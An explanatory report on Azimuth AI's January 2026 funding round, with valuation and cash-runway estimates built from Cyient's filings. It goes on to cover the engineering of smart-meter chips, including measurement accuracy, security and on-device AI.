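# Azimuth AI's January 2026 funding round and its smart-meter chip

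## Azimuth AI and the January 2026 funding round

Azimuth AI is a semiconductor company with offices in Sacramento, California, and Hyderabad, India. It designs chips for electricity meters and other utility and industrial equipment. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched the company's first product, the ARKA GKT-1, in New Delhi on 17 November 2025. On 5 January 2026, Azimuth AI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round led by the investment firm Jetha Global. Two existing investors, the venture capital firms Moneta Ventures and AUM Ventures, put in more money, and some new investors whom Azimuth did not name also took part.

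Azimuth did not disclose the amount raised, its valuation or a budget, and said little about the purpose of the round. Praveen Yasarapu, the chief executive, described the coming phase as one "defined by production deployments and scale", and the company expected its chip to reach production volumes later in 2026. Without the missing figures, readers cannot tell whether the money covers the whole cost of bringing a chip into volume production or only a few months of it.

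The earlier funding is easier to check because one of Azimuth's shareholders, the Indian engineering company Cyient, is publicly traded and has to publish accounts. Those accounts allow some estimates of what Azimuth was worth in 2024, how fast it spent money, and when it was likely to need more.

### The company, its chip and its new lead investor

Yasarapu and Sridevi Badiga founded the company in 2022, according to Venture Intelligence's *Chip design player Azimuth AI raises seed funding from AUM Ventures*. Cyient's *Information of a transaction* (2024), a notice to the Indian stock exchanges, lists 2023 as the year of incorporation, so the founders may have worked together for some months before registering the business.

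Azimuth is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. It avoids the cost of a factory but still has to pay for engineers, design licences, manufacturing masks and tests before it sells any chips.

The ARKA GKT-1 is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that holds the processors, memory, measurement circuits and connections to other parts. It is also a custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), designed for one application or customer, whereas software adapts a general-purpose chip to many kinds of product. Azimuth markets its chips for edge AI, which means running a trained AI model on the device that collects the data, here the meter, instead of in a data centre.

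According to Azimuth, the ARKA GKT-1 was in qualification and customer testing in January 2026. Qualification is the set of stress and reliability tests that a chip must pass before volume sale. It begins after the company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, and receives samples back. After qualification comes the production ramp, when output rises from sample quantities to a steady volume. Much of the spending on a chip comes before the ramp and most of the sales come after it, so a young company at this stage usually depends on its investors' money.

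Jetha Global describes itself as a technology investment firm that invests in public and private markets and backs founder-led companies as they move from product development to production. Karan Danthi, its founder and chief investment officer, attributed the investment mainly to Azimuth's team, citing leadership experience at companies such as Intel and a record of more than 30 successful SoC tape-outs and high-volume ramps. Chowdhry (2024), in *Azimuth AI*, had already credited the team with more than 30 silicon products in December 2024, when Azimuth was still raising money to turn its own first design into a product. The count must therefore come largely from the engineers' previous jobs. It is good evidence that they know how to bring a chip to market, but it shows less about Azimuth itself, a small company that has yet to do so under its own name.

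### The rounds before January 2026

The earliest investment on record is a seed round from AUM Ventures, a firm in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, the Abu Dhabi Global Market. Venture Intelligence reported the round without an amount. The money was for a first SoC for a global original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a company that sells finished equipment under its own name. The OEM, unnamed in the reports, specialised in smart-city products.

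Next, on 24 October 2024, Cyient told the exchanges that it would buy 27.3% of Azimuth for $7.25 million in cash through a US subsidiary, Cyient Semiconductors Inc. It expected to complete the purchase by the end of November and gave Azimuth's projected turnover for calendar 2025 as $2.7 million.

Cyient's managing director, Krishna Bodanapu, explained the reasoning to analysts the same day, in Cyient's *Q2 FY25 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). Cyient had just sold part of its stake in a manufacturing subsidiary for about ₹875 crore (slightly over $100 million) and meant to put most of the proceeds into semiconductors. An analyst asked why that business should grow now when it had failed to grow in six or seven years. Bodanapu replied that Cyient had lost contracts because it would design chips for customers but was reluctant to supply them, and that the real value lay in doing both. Azimuth,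 which sells its own chips, fitted that plan. Cyient (2024) also cited the Indian government's support for domestic chip design in its press release four days later.

Cyient's subsidiary Cyient Semiconductors helped develop the ARKA GKT-1, and Cyient can gain from the chip as both a shareholder and a supplier. Its praise for the chip therefore carries about the same weight as Azimuth's own.

Azimuth announced its third investment, an $11.5 million round, on 11 December 2024. Cyient and Moneta Ventures led the round, with Growth Factory and AUM Ventures taking part, according to FinSMEs' *Azimuth AI Closes $11.5M Funding Round*. Moneta and Growth Factory are both Sacramento firms. Bodanapu and Ramya Mohan, both Cyient executives, joined Azimuth's board, as did Ashu Bhalla of Moneta. According to its announcement on VCAonline, the company planned to spend the money on turning its first SoC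 into a product for the OEM, on hiring, and on partnerships for later chips.

The $11.5 million almost certainly includes Cyient's $7.25 million, so adding the two sums would count the same money twice. Cyient signed its share purchase agreement on 29 November 2024, twelve days before Azimuth announced the round and named Cyient as a lead investor. The accounts allow a more exact check. In its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), Cyient divided the ₹612 million it had paid into ₹402 million of goodwill (the part of a price that exceeds the identifiable assets), about ₹30 million for customer relationships, and about ₹180 million for its share of Azimuth's net assets. Cyient's final stake was 27.62%, which implies that Azimuth had net assets of about ₹650 million, or $7.7 million, after Cyient bought in.

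That is a plausible figure if the whole round came to $11.5 million and the company had already spent or owed a few million on its design. If the $11.5 million had come on top of Cyient's payment, investors would have put in $18.75 million, and about $11 million of it would have gone before the end of November. Little money arrived later. Azimuth's net assets of ₹483 million on 31 March 2025 and its loss of ₹176 million since the purchase add up to ₹659 million, close to the starting figure. Azimuth's accounts for the period are unaudited, but the figures are consistent with each other. If the round totalled $11.5 million, the other investors supplied $4.25 million between them.

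### What Azimuth was worth in 2024

Dividing the $7.25 million price of Cyient's stake by the 27.3% that Cyient first announced values Azimuth AI at about $26.6 million. Using the final figure of 27.62% gives $26.2 million. At that final percentage, Cyient's 5,825,632 shares imply a total of about 21.1 million shares, at $1.24 each.

A company's pre-money valuation is its value before new money comes in, and its post-money valuation includes that money. The $26.2 million is a post-money figure for the December round only if Cyient bought new shares and the 27.62% was its stake after everyone else had invested. If Cyient had bought from existing shareholders, the cash would have gone to them instead of Azimuth. If the other investors had bought their $4.25 million of shares afterwards at the same price, the post-money valuation would have been about $30.5 million and Cyient's stake would have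 fallen to about 24%.

Both conditions probably hold. Cyient made its agreement with Azimuth itself, which suggests that it bought new shares, since sellers of existing shares would normally be parties to the contract. Azimuth's net assets of $7.7 million are also hard to explain if only $4.25 million of the round reached the company. As for timing, Cyient was still using 27.62% to calculate its share of Azimuth's net assets on 31 March 2025, well after the round had closed.

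Investors valued the company at roughly $15 million before the round, based on a post-money value of about $26 million less the $11.5 million raised. The headline valuation in the contract may have been somewhat higher, because venture investors usually count employee stock options and an accounting percentage may leave them out.

Cyient paid mostly for Azimuth's prospects. Goodwill made up about two thirds of the price, and Azimuth had no revenue in the four months after the purchase. The purchase valued the company at around ten times its projected turnover of $2.7 million for 2025, a year that had not yet begun.

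### How long the money could last

Azimuth lost ₹176 million in the four months to March 2025, or ₹44 million (a little over $500,000) a month. At that rate, its remaining net assets of ₹483 million would have lasted eleven months, until about the end of February 2026.

The spending seems to have slowed a little. In Cyient's *Directors Reports* for the year to March 2026, its share of losses from its joint venture and associate was ₹113 million, up from ₹49 million the year before. All of the ₹49 million came from Azimuth. If the same is true of the ₹113 million, and if Cyient's stake stayed close to 27.62% for most of the year, Azimuth lost roughly ₹400 million that year, just under $5 million. On that basis, the 2024 money would have run out around June 2026.

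Losses show only roughly how much cash a company has used, since it may pay its factory or licensors in large instalments. Even so, by both estimates, Azimuth had only a few months of its earlier funding left at the time of the January round. The company presented the raise as a sign of growing investor confidence, and it may have been one, but Azimuth also needed to raise money at about that time to reach production.

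The size of the round is undisclosed. The same estimates suggest that $5 million would fund about another year at the recent pace of spending, but not the extra costs of a production ramp, such as wafers that the company must order before customers pay. A round of $15 million would leave room for the ramp and for work on a second chip.

### The ₹150 crore figure

The Indian business newspaper Mint reported that ₹150 crore, about $17 million, was invested in the chip. That is about $5.5 million more than Azimuth's funding with published amounts, which totals $11.5 million.

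Azimuth's losses make the gap look wider. They total less than ₹60 crore for the sixteen months from the end of November 2024 to March 2026, which includes time after the launch. Spending before November 2024 would add to this, but probably not enough to reach ₹150 crore, based on the figures above.

The seed round, whose size is unknown, may account for some of the difference, and Cyient Semiconductors may account for more. FilingReader (2025), in a summary that software generated from company filings, describes the chip's platform as a combination of Azimuth's architecture with Cyient Semiconductors' expertise in mixed-signal, power and low-energy chips. Mixed-signal chips handle both continuous signals, such as a voltage, and digital ones. Bodanapu called the project turnkey, a term for work in which a contractor takes a chip from design to supply. If Cyient Semiconductors paid its own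 engineers, their cost would appear in its books and not in Azimuth's. The OEM customer may have paid for part of the development, which would reduce Azimuth's reported losses. The ₹150 crore may also include money that the partners had committed but not yet spent.

None of these explanations is confirmed, so it is safer to treat the ₹150 crore as an estimate of the whole project's cost, whoever paid, than as money Azimuth raised.

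### How the sums compare with other chip companies

Azimuth is a small company by the standards of its industry. EdgeCortix, another fabless edge AI company, received nearly $100 million in funding between December 2024 and August 2025, according to *EdgeCortix* (Chowdhry, 2025). That is more than eight times Azimuth's December 2024 round, though part of it was government awards, which do not require the founders to give up shares. EdgeCortix competes on computing performance because its processors are mainly for running AI models quickly on little power. Azimuth sells a meter chip in which AI is one function among several and the price per unit matters a great deal. It can operate on less money, but it is also less able to absorb a failed design or a late customer.

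In May 2026 Cyient Semiconductors, the subsidiary under which Cyient set up its Azimuth stake, announced financing of about $30 million in total, with the Indian financial group Edelweiss. The equity valuation was about $500 million, roughly nineteen times the value that the 2024 purchase implied for Azimuth, and may include some value for the Azimuth stake. The two businesses are quite different, as Cyient Semiconductors works on power semiconductors and custom chips for a range of customers. In December 2025 Cyient's board also approved buying a majority of another chip company, Kinetic Technologies, through the subsidiary. Cyient Semiconductors plans to use the new money for product development, a testing and validation facility in India, and working capital for larger programmes. Azimuth faces the same kinds of costs on the way to volume production.

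### What a new round does to existing shareholders

When a company issues new shares, everyone who does not buy some ends up with a smaller percentage. The effect depends on the pre-money valuation, V, and the new money, I. If the company has N shares, each costs V/N, so the new investors receive I × N/V shares and the total rises to N × (V + I)/V. A holder who began with a fraction s and bought nothing therefore ends with

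s × V / (V + I).

The table applies this to Cyient's 27.62%. The valuations and amounts are assumptions for illustration, since Azimuth published neither.

| Assumed value before the round | Assumed new money | Cyient's stake if it bought nothing | Cost to Cyient of keeping 27.62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $5 million | 23.7% | $1.4 million |
| $30 million | $15 million | 18.4% | $4.1 million |
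| $60 million | $5 million | 25.5% | $1.4 million |
| $60 million | $15 million | 22.1% | $4.1 million |

Cyient's percentage stake can shrink without its shares losing value. At a pre-money value of $60 million, they would be worth about $16.6 million, more than twice what Cyient paid, whether Azimuth raised $5 million or $15 million. Cyient would lose if the new price per share fell below the old one, which would mean a pre-money value of less than about $26 million.

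Azimuth did not name Cyient among the January investors, but the announcement did not list every participant, so Cyient may still have invested. Cyient's later accounts do not settle whether it did. Cyient valued its interest in Azimuth at ₹563 million in March 2025. A year later, its *Integrated Filing* of audited results gave a total of ₹499 million for all investments of this type. Subtracting a ₹113 million share of losses from the 2025 value gives ₹450 million, which leaves about ₹49 million unexplained. A new payment to Azimuth could explain the difference, but so could a weaker rupee, which raises the rupee value of an American holding, or the accounting gain that a shareholder records when new investors pay a higher price per share. Cyient also wrote ₹278 million off its non-current assets that year, and if any of that write-off applied to Azimuth, the unexplained amount would change.

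The note on associates in Cyient's 2025-26 annual report should give its current stake in Azimuth. The amount raised would usually appear in Form D, a short notice that American companies generally file with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of first selling shares privately. The two numbers together would give the valuation. For example, if Cyient bought no shares in the round and its stake fell to 23%, the January investors would own about 16.7% of Azimuth. If they had paid $8 million for that stake, the company would have been worth about $48 million after the round.

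## What a smart-meter chip has to do

Azimuth's first market for the ARKA GKT-1 is companies that make smart electricity meters. They need a chip that measures energy accurately enough for billing, whether the customer is charging a phone or running a whole house. The chip must also store the readings, pass them on for the utility to collect and, in many meters, control a switch that cuts off the supply.

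Azimuth has published little about how its chip does these things. Several established chip companies have published detailed descriptions of their own metering chips, which show roughly what the ARKA GKT-1 has to match.

### From the mains to a stream of numbers

A single-phase meter, the kind in most homes, measures the voltage between the two supply wires and the current through one of them. The chip runs at about 3 volts, so sensors must first turn both quantities into small signals. Texas Instruments' *One-Phase Shunt Power Meter Reference Design With Isolated ADC* (2024) shows a typical arrangement. A reference design is a tested circuit that a chip company publishes for customers to adapt.

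A chain of resistors reduces the mains voltage before it reaches the chip. A 230 V supply swings between +325 V and −325 V in every cycle, but the signal at the chip swings by 246 millivolts (mV) either way. To measure current, the design uses a shunt, a resistor of 3 thousandths of an ohm in the path of the current. The voltage across the shunt is proportional to the current through it, so 15 A, the most this design measures, produces a swing of 63.6 mV.

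Shunts also give off heat, about 0.7 W for this one at 15 A. The heat rises with the square of the current, so it would reach almost 11 W at 60 A. A meter for a whole house therefore needs either a shunt of lower resistance, which gives a weaker signal, or a current transformer (CT), a coil around the wire that produces a small copy of the current.

The signals then enter the analog front end, the circuits that turn them into numbers. In this design, an amplifier makes the current signal 16 times larger. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then measures both signals at the same instants, 4,000 times a second, or 80 times in each cycle of a 50 Hz supply. The ADC is a delta-sigma type, which takes very fast, coarse readings and filters them into fewer, finer ones. Each sample combines 1,024 readings.

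### From samples to energy

The processor first removes any constant offset from the samples, the opening step in NXP's *Low-Power Real-Time Algorithm for Metering Applications* (2021). Without that step, a small constant error in both channels would multiply into power that the customer never used. For a batch of N samples of voltage v and current i, the processor then calculates:

V_rms = √((1/N) Σ v²)

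I_rms = √((1/N) Σ i²)

P = (1/N) Σ v·i

The RMS (root mean square) value of an alternating voltage is the steady voltage that would heat a resistor just as much. P is the active power, the rate at which the customer uses energy.

The versions in Texas Instruments (2025) add scaling factors, which convert the ADC's numbers into volts, amps and watts, and small corrections for noise and for leakage between the channels. Noise affects the RMS values more than the active power because squaring makes every noise contribution positive, so the contributions add up. In the product v·i, random noise is negative about as often as it is positive and mostly averages out.

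Suppose a home draws 5 A at 230 V with a power factor of 0.9. The apparent power is the RMS voltage times the RMS current, or 230 × 5 = 1,150 volt-amperes. The power factor is the ratio of active power to apparent power, so the active power is 1,150 × 0.9 = 1,035 W. Over an hour the meter adds 1.035 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to its total. A meter that used apparent power instead would overstate the bill by 11%.

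The two powers differ because the current is out of step with the voltage. For smooth sine waves, the power factor equals cos φ, where φ is the angle between the voltage and current. A power factor of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26° in a 360° cycle. During part of each cycle, the voltage and current have opposite signs and energy flows back towards the grid. The sum Σ v·i subtracts that energy. It is also correct for the jagged currents drawn by phone chargers and LED lamps, for which the cosine formula fails.

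The software finds reactive power, which measures this back-and-forth flow, by repeating the calculation with the voltage samples shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For the home in the example, the result is about 501 volt-amperes reactive. Texas Instruments' software keeps separate totals for the energy the customer imports and exports, which matters for homes with solar panels. It also sends a pulse each time a fixed amount of energy has passed, so a tester can compare the meter with a reference instrument. At 1,000 pulses per kWh, for instance, the 1,035 W load would produce a pulse about every 3.5 seconds.

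A small processor can do all this arithmetic. The program in the Texas Instruments design takes about 33 kilobytes (KB) of flash, the memory that keeps its contents without power, and 9 KB of working memory (RAM). The design's processor runs at about 80 MHz, which allows some 20,000 clock cycles for each pair of samples. *Growing Need of Processing Technologies in Smart E-Meters*, a Texas Instruments brief by Aysola and Kaheri, attributes the demand for more processing power to newer capabilities such as two-way communication with the utility. Any AI model would add to the processing load.

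### Why timing matters

The formula for active power works only if each voltage sample and its matching current sample come from the same instant. A delay in one channel changes the measured angle between them. If the phase error is δ, the meter calculates with cos(φ + δ) instead of cos φ. For small errors, the size of the resulting energy error, as a fraction of the true value, is about

δ × tan φ

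with δ in radians. At a power factor of 1, φ and tan φ are both zero and a small phase error has almost no effect. At a power factor of 0.5, φ is 60° and tan φ is 1.73. A phase error of 0.1°, or 0.00175 radians, then causes an energy error of 0.00175 × 1.73 = 0.003, or about 0.3%. On a 50 Hz supply, 0.1° lasts less than 6 millionths of a second.

Current transformers (CTs) are a common source of such errors, because their magnetic cores shift the signal slightly in time. Texas Instruments (2026) lists the phase errors for several CT classes in minutes, or sixtieths of a degree. The table converts them into energy errors for a meter that does not correct them.

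| CT accuracy class | Phase error | Energy error at power factor 0.9 | Energy error at power factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 minutes | 0.07% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 10 minutes | 0.14% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 60 minutes | 0.8% | 3.0% |

CTs that open to clip around a wire can be worse. *Measurement Errors Due to CT Phase Shift*, from the meter maker Continental Control Systems, gives typical phase errors of 1° to 2° for most of them and 0.2° to 0.5° for solid ones. The output of these CTs usually runs ahead of the true current. A motor's current lags the voltage, so this error makes the measured angle between them too small and the reading too high.

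A metering chip can correct most of this by delaying one stream of samples. At 4,000 samples a second, a one-sample delay is 4.5° of a 50 Hz cycle, which is far too coarse, so the software estimates values between samples. The method in Texas Instruments (2024) adjusts the delay in steps of 1/256 of a sample, or 0.0176°. Rounding to the nearest step puts the correction off by at most half a step, which leaves an energy error of at most 0.03% at a power factor of 0.5.

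That figure assumes a constant phase error, but a CT's phase shift varies with the current. In one set of Texas Instruments tests, the active energy error stayed within 0.1% when voltage and current were in step. At a power factor of 0.5, the errors grew at higher currents, which the company attributed to the CT's changing phase shift. A single correction cannot remove this error completely. Even if the chip provides a precise delay, the meter maker still has to choose a good sensor and calibrate it with the chip.

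### Accuracy classes and dynamic range

Standards sort meters into accuracy classes. The class number is the largest error, in percent, that a meter may show over most of its current range at a power factor of 1. A class 1 meter may record a 1,000 W load as 990 W to 1,010 W, and a class 0.2 meter may record it as 998 W to 1,002 W. The limits are looser at very low currents and at low power factors.

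The accuracy class in a chip's documents describes what a well-designed meter can achieve with that chip. The current sensor adds its own error, and the total can exceed the sum of the two. Continental Control Systems' *Metering System Accuracy* (2017) explains that a 0.2% meter with 0.3% current transformers may be off by more than 0.5%, partly because of phase errors. Formal approval tests apply to the complete meter.

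The meter also has to stay accurate over a wide range of currents. Its dynamic range is the ratio of the largest to the smallest current it must measure within its accuracy limits. A meter that works from 20 mA to 60 A has a dynamic range of 3,000 to 1. At 230 V and a power factor of 1, those currents correspond to 4.6 W, about the consumption of one LED lamp, and 13.8 kW, enough for several large appliances at once.

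Small currents are hard for the analog front end to measure. A 0.3-milliohm shunt, which gives off about 1 W of heat at 60 A, produces only 6 microvolts at 20 mA. Measuring that to within 1% means keeping the error below 0.06 microvolts. The same converter also handles the voltage signal, which is far larger, about 174 mV RMS in the Texas Instruments design. A leak of one part in three million from the voltage channel into the current channel would use up the whole error allowance. Texas Instruments therefore keeps the voltage signal well below the converter's maximum input, which reduces the leakage but makes the voltage reading slightly less accurate. Calibration can subtract much of the remaining leakage.

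An accuracy figure for any metering chip means little without the range of currents over which it holds, and published ranges vary a good deal. The single-phase Texas Instruments design achieves 0.5% accuracy from 50 mA to 15 A, or 300 to 1, which suits an appliance better than a whole house. Mouser's *Texas Instruments ADS131M08MET-EVM Metrology Evaluation Module*, a distributor's page, describes a three-phase test board that supports class 0.1 accuracy and that Texas Instruments tested from 0.1 A to 100 A, or 1,000 to 1.

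### What fits on one chip

One chip can hold most of the electronics in a meter, but parts that have to handle high voltages or large currents, or that vary from one utility to another, usually stay off it. The table shows the division.

| Function | Often on the metering chip | Usually outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Amplifiers and ADC | Shunt or CT, and the resistors that divide the voltage |
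| Calculation | Processor and its memory | |
| Storage | Flash for the program, settings and energy totals | Extra memory for long records |
| Timekeeping | Real-time clock | Crystal and backup battery |
| Display | Driver circuits, on some chips | The display panel |
| Communication | Wired data ports | Radio or cellular module |
| Disconnection | A control signal | The switch and the circuit that moves it |
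| Power | Low-voltage regulators | The supply that converts mains to a few volts |

Flash memory wears out, which complicates storage. Microchip rates the flash in one of its metering chips at 100,000 write and erase cycles. A program that rewrote the energy total in the same place every 15 minutes would reach that limit in under three years. The software has to spread its writes over the memory or make fewer of them, for example by saving the total when it detects a power failure. The clock also matters for billing, since many tariffs charge more at certain hours.

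The communication hardware is usually separate from the chip because utilities use different networks. CyanConnode's *Omnimesh In-Meter Gateway* (2025) describes a unit that fits inside the meter and connects it to a radio mesh, in which meters relay one another's data. If the mesh fails, the unit switches to a cellular link, which has two SIM cards and can change operators. *Smart Electric Meters*, from the Indian supplier Polaris, describes radio and cellular modules that a technician can swap on site. With separate modules, a meter maker can sell one basic design to several utilities and replace the radio when a mobile operator retires an old network. The ARKA GKT-1 would probably work with such a module, since the launch descriptions mention no radio.

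The disconnection switch must carry the house's full current, so the chip only signals it to open or close. Genus Power's *Saksham 145 Single Phase Smart Meter with Integrated Cellular / RF Module* (2024) describes an Indian meter with such a switch. The utility can remotely connect or disconnect the supply and manage the meter if it detects theft. The meter also disconnects the customer when the load is too high and reconnects automatically when the load falls.

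### Why the switch needs security

Remote disconnection saves the utility a visit, but it also lets whoever controls the meters cut off customers. An attacker who took over a million meters, each supplying a home that draws 1,035 W, could remove about a gigawatt of demand at once, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second, so suddenly losing that much demand, or switching all the homes back on together, could disturb the supply to other customers. Faulty software could do similar damage.

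The first defence is secure boot. The chip maker or meter maker stores a small piece of trusted code and a public key in the chip, where nobody can change them later. Each time the meter starts, that code checks the main program's digital signature and runs the program only if the holder of the matching private key has signed it. The same check protects updates that arrive over the network, because an attacker without the private key cannot sign a false update.

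Signatures alone do not stop an attacker from reinstalling an old program that has a known flaw and a valid signature. The Microchip chip has a block of write-once memory for a counter that can only go up, which lets a meter reject any version older than the one it already has. Each half of the chip's flash can hold a program, so the meter can keep running one program while it receives another, and can return to the first if the update fails.

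The chip also has to protect the secret keys that the meter uses to encrypt its readings and to check that commands come from the utility. Microchip's chip can move keys from protected storage straight to the encryption circuit without passing them through the processor, so a fault in the main program is less likely to expose them. The meter maker can also disable the debug port, which engineers use to read and change the chip's memory during development. Meters hang in hallways and on outside walls, where an attacker can take one down and study it. A utility should therefore give each meter its own keys, so that breaking into one does not give access to the others.

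When the Microchip chip detects physical tampering, it records the time and can erase its keys immediately. A separate current channel helps detect electricity theft, which is much more common. The current that enters a house through the live wire should return through the neutral wire. If the meter measures 5 A in one and 2 A in the other, some of the current is taking another path, possibly because someone has bypassed part of the meter.

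The chip's security mainly stops attackers from getting in through the meter or its network, and from using one stolen meter to get into many others. An attacker who breaks into the utility's central system could still disconnect customers without defeating any meter, because even a chip that checks every command will carry out a valid one. The utility's own software would have to limit how many meters one operator can switch off in an hour.

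### Three existing designs

Microchip's chip is an example of a highly integrated design. It has two Arm Cortex-M4F processors, which are common in embedded products. One runs at up to 200 MHz and handles the application, including communication and security. The other runs at up to 240 MHz and handles the measurements, so a burst of network traffic need not delay them. The chip has up to 2 megabytes (MB) of flash and 512 KB of main RAM, with another 48 KB reserved for the measurement processor. It supports meters up to class 0.2 and includes a display driver.

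Its analog front end has five 24-bit channels with a dynamic range of 102 decibels, so the largest signal is about 126,000 times the noise. If 60 A produced the largest signal, 20 mA would produce one about 42 times the noise. Averaging 4,000 samples would reduce the random error in active power at 20 mA to roughly 0.04%, well within class 0.2. Each channel uses less than 2.5 milliwatts.

NXP's *50 MHz, Mainstream Precision Metrology Microcontrollers based on Arm® Cortex®-M0+* (2025) covers a simpler family, the KM1x. These chips have one 50 MHz processor, up to 128 KB of flash and up to 16 KB of RAM. NXP offers them for single-chip meters with one, two or three phases. They include a measurement front end, a phase-correction circuit, a temperature-compensated clock, a random number generator and tamper detection. The Texas Instruments program needs 33 KB of flash and 9 KB of RAM, so the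 KM1x has enough memory for measurement but little room for large communication or security software.

The Texas Instruments design splits the work between two chips. An ADC takes the measurements, and a small general-purpose processor with 64 KB of flash and 32 KB of RAM does the calculations. The company argues for this approach in another design, described in Electronics For You's *Single Phase Shunt E-Meter Reference Design*. It says that rising demands for accuracy and processing have made it hard to rely on a single metering SoC. With two chips, a meter maker can change the processor without redesigning the measurement circuit.

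Texas Instruments sells both parts, so it has an interest in the argument for separate chips. Microchip combines class 0.2 measurement with two fast processors on one chip. The case for separate chips is stronger in three-phase meters that use shunts, because each shunt sits at a different mains voltage. The converter in the Texas Instruments design contains an insulating barrier that keeps those voltages away from the processor. In a single-phase meter, a single chip saves parts and board space, and Azimuth has chosen that approach.

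### What is public about the ARKA GKT-1

Azimuth does not appear to have published a datasheet listing the chip's electrical limits, memory and functions. Most public descriptions repeat one sentence from the launch. According to Evertiq's *Azimuth AI, Cyient launch ‘India’s first-gen IP powered silicon chip’* (2025), the chip combines multi-core custom computing, advanced analog sensing, memory and intelligent power management. The companies aim it at smart utilities, metering, battery management, smart cities and industrial automation.

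Das (2025) reports in *India-made 40nm chip to power smart meters by June* that the chip is a 40-nanometre (nm) design. The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology. The most advanced processors use processes of about 3 nm, but a meter chip has little need for them because its calculations are modest and analog circuits gain much less than digital ones from smaller transistors. A 40 nm process is sensible for this kind of product, but it doesn't indicate the chip's accuracy or speed.

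Bodanapu, Cyient's managing director, said in Lokmat Times' *Cyient, Azimuth launch semiconductor chip with wide range of applications* (2025) that Azimuth led the design and will sell the chip, Cyient Semiconductors developed it, and a factory outside India makes it. He also called it a "power chip", a term engineers normally use for chips that convert or switch substantial amounts of power. The distributor IBS Electronics' *Cyient & Azimuth AI Launch ARKA GKT-1* (2025) lists power control among its functions, along with sensing and computing. The descriptions do not specify whether this means circuits for managing batteries, something else, or just regulators for the chip's own supply, which are the only power circuits an ordinary metering chip needs.

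The comparison below uses the published figures for the other designs.

| | Microchip chip | NXP KM1x | Texas Instruments design | ARKA GKT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Two Cortex-M4F, up to 200 and 240 MHz | One Cortex-M0+, 50 MHz | One Cortex-M0+, about 80 MHz | Several custom cores; type and speed unpublished |
| Flash | Up to 2 MB | Up to 128 KB | 64 KB | Unpublished |
| RAM | Up to 512 KB, plus 48 KB for measurement | 16 KB | 32 KB | Unpublished |
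| Measurement | Five 24-bit channels | Front end with two adjustable amplifiers | Two 16-bit channels, on a separate chip | "Advanced analog sensing"; no figures |
| Accuracy | Up to class 0.2 | No figure in the product summary | Within 0.5% from 50 mA to 15 A | Unpublished |

Microchip's chip also has the four features in the ARKA GKT-1's launch description: more than one processor, an analog front end, memory and power regulation. Any advantage must therefore come from the performance of Azimuth's custom cores and analog circuits, or from the price. The company claims up to ten times the performance of general-purpose chips, but without specifications readers cannot tell which chips or tasks it means.

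Azimuth has also not published the chip's power draw, range of currents, number of phases, operating temperatures or data ports. The funding announcement in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Azimuth AI Secures New Funding to Scale Edge-AI Semiconductor Platform* (2026) mentions "enhanced security" but not secure start-up, key storage or tamper detection. In August 2026, Cyient's *Investor Day* (2026) presentations listed a custom smart-metering chip among the group's products, again without specifications.

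The ARKA GKT-1 has no public datasheet, but meter makers could not have begun testing it without specifications. Small chip companies often share these only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. For an outsider, the most useful missing figures are the accuracy class and the current range over which it holds, because a chip that falls short on either cannot go into a billing meter, however capable its processors are. Memory size is the next most useful, since it limits the security software and any AI model that the meter can run.

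## Running AI inside an electricity meter

A smart meter measures voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually reports only one energy reading every 15 or 30 minutes. AI on the device could use the detailed measurements before the meter discards them. Alternatively, the utility can analyse the reported readings on its own servers, which costs very little per customer.

Servers already identify large appliances and suspicious consumption well enough for commercial use. Running AI in the meter has a clearer advantage for finding failing connections and for reacting to local conditions when the network is slow or down.

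| Task | Input data | Typical model | Output | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying appliances | Total power, or the current waveform | Decision trees or a small neural network | Which appliances are on, or how much energy each used | Misleading advice to the customer |
| Detecting theft | Consumption history, live and neutral currents, transformer totals | A classifier that scores unusual patterns | A ranked list of premises to inspect | A wasted visit, or an accusation against an honest customer |
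| Finding failing connections | Voltage and current from second to second, or the waveform | Regression or a small neural network | An alarm for the repair team | An undetected fire risk, or a needless repair visit |
| Forecasting and controlling load | Past load, time, weather, local voltage | Regression or a small neural network | Expected demand, or a command to a car charger | An overloaded transformer, or a car without enough charge by morning |

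### How much data a meter would have to send

Two channels at 4,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample produce 16,000 bytes a second, or about 1.4 gigabytes (GB) a day. A day of quarter-hour readings is 96 numbers, which take up 384 bytes at four bytes each, about 3.6 million times less.

Sending the full stream would take a continuous 128 kilobits a second. A home broadband line could carry that, but hundreds of meters often share one radio mesh. A utility with a million meters would also have to store or process 1.4 million GB a day.

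A meter can send more detail than quarter-hour readings without sending its entire raw waveform. If it reports its average power every 8 seconds, it sends 10,800 numbers a day, or about 22 kB at two bytes each. It could also save and send one second of raw waveform (16 kB) only when something unusual happens. Local AI has to be better than these options as well as quarter-hour readings.

Researchers often design for lower sampling rates because existing meters already supply data at those rates. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026) lists a small memory footprint and compatibility with low-frequency meters among its requirements. It describes readings taken seconds to minutes apart as a better match for many installed meters than fast waveform sampling.

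### Fitting a model into a meter chip

A processor running a neural network mostly performs multiply-adds, in which it multiplies an input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds the product to a running total. A small model with 50,000 eight-bit weights needs about 50 kB of flash. If the model applies each weight to about 20 parts of the signal, one pass takes about a million multiply-adds. A 100 MHz processor that completes one multiply-add per clock cycle finishes the pass in about 10 milliseconds.

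Running that model once a second uses 1% of the processor's time, and running it on every cycle of a 50 Hz supply uses 50%. The simplest processors need several clock cycles for each multiply-add, so they could run the model once a second but could not run it on every mains cycle.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The Texas Instruments measurement program takes 33 KB of the 64 KB of flash on its processor, so a 50 kB model would not fit beside it. An NXP KM1x chip with 128 KB of flash could hold the model and a measurement program of the same size, but would have only about 45 KB left for communication and security. Microchip's 2 MB chip has ample space. The model also needs RAM for its intermediate results, and the KM1x has at most 16 KB.

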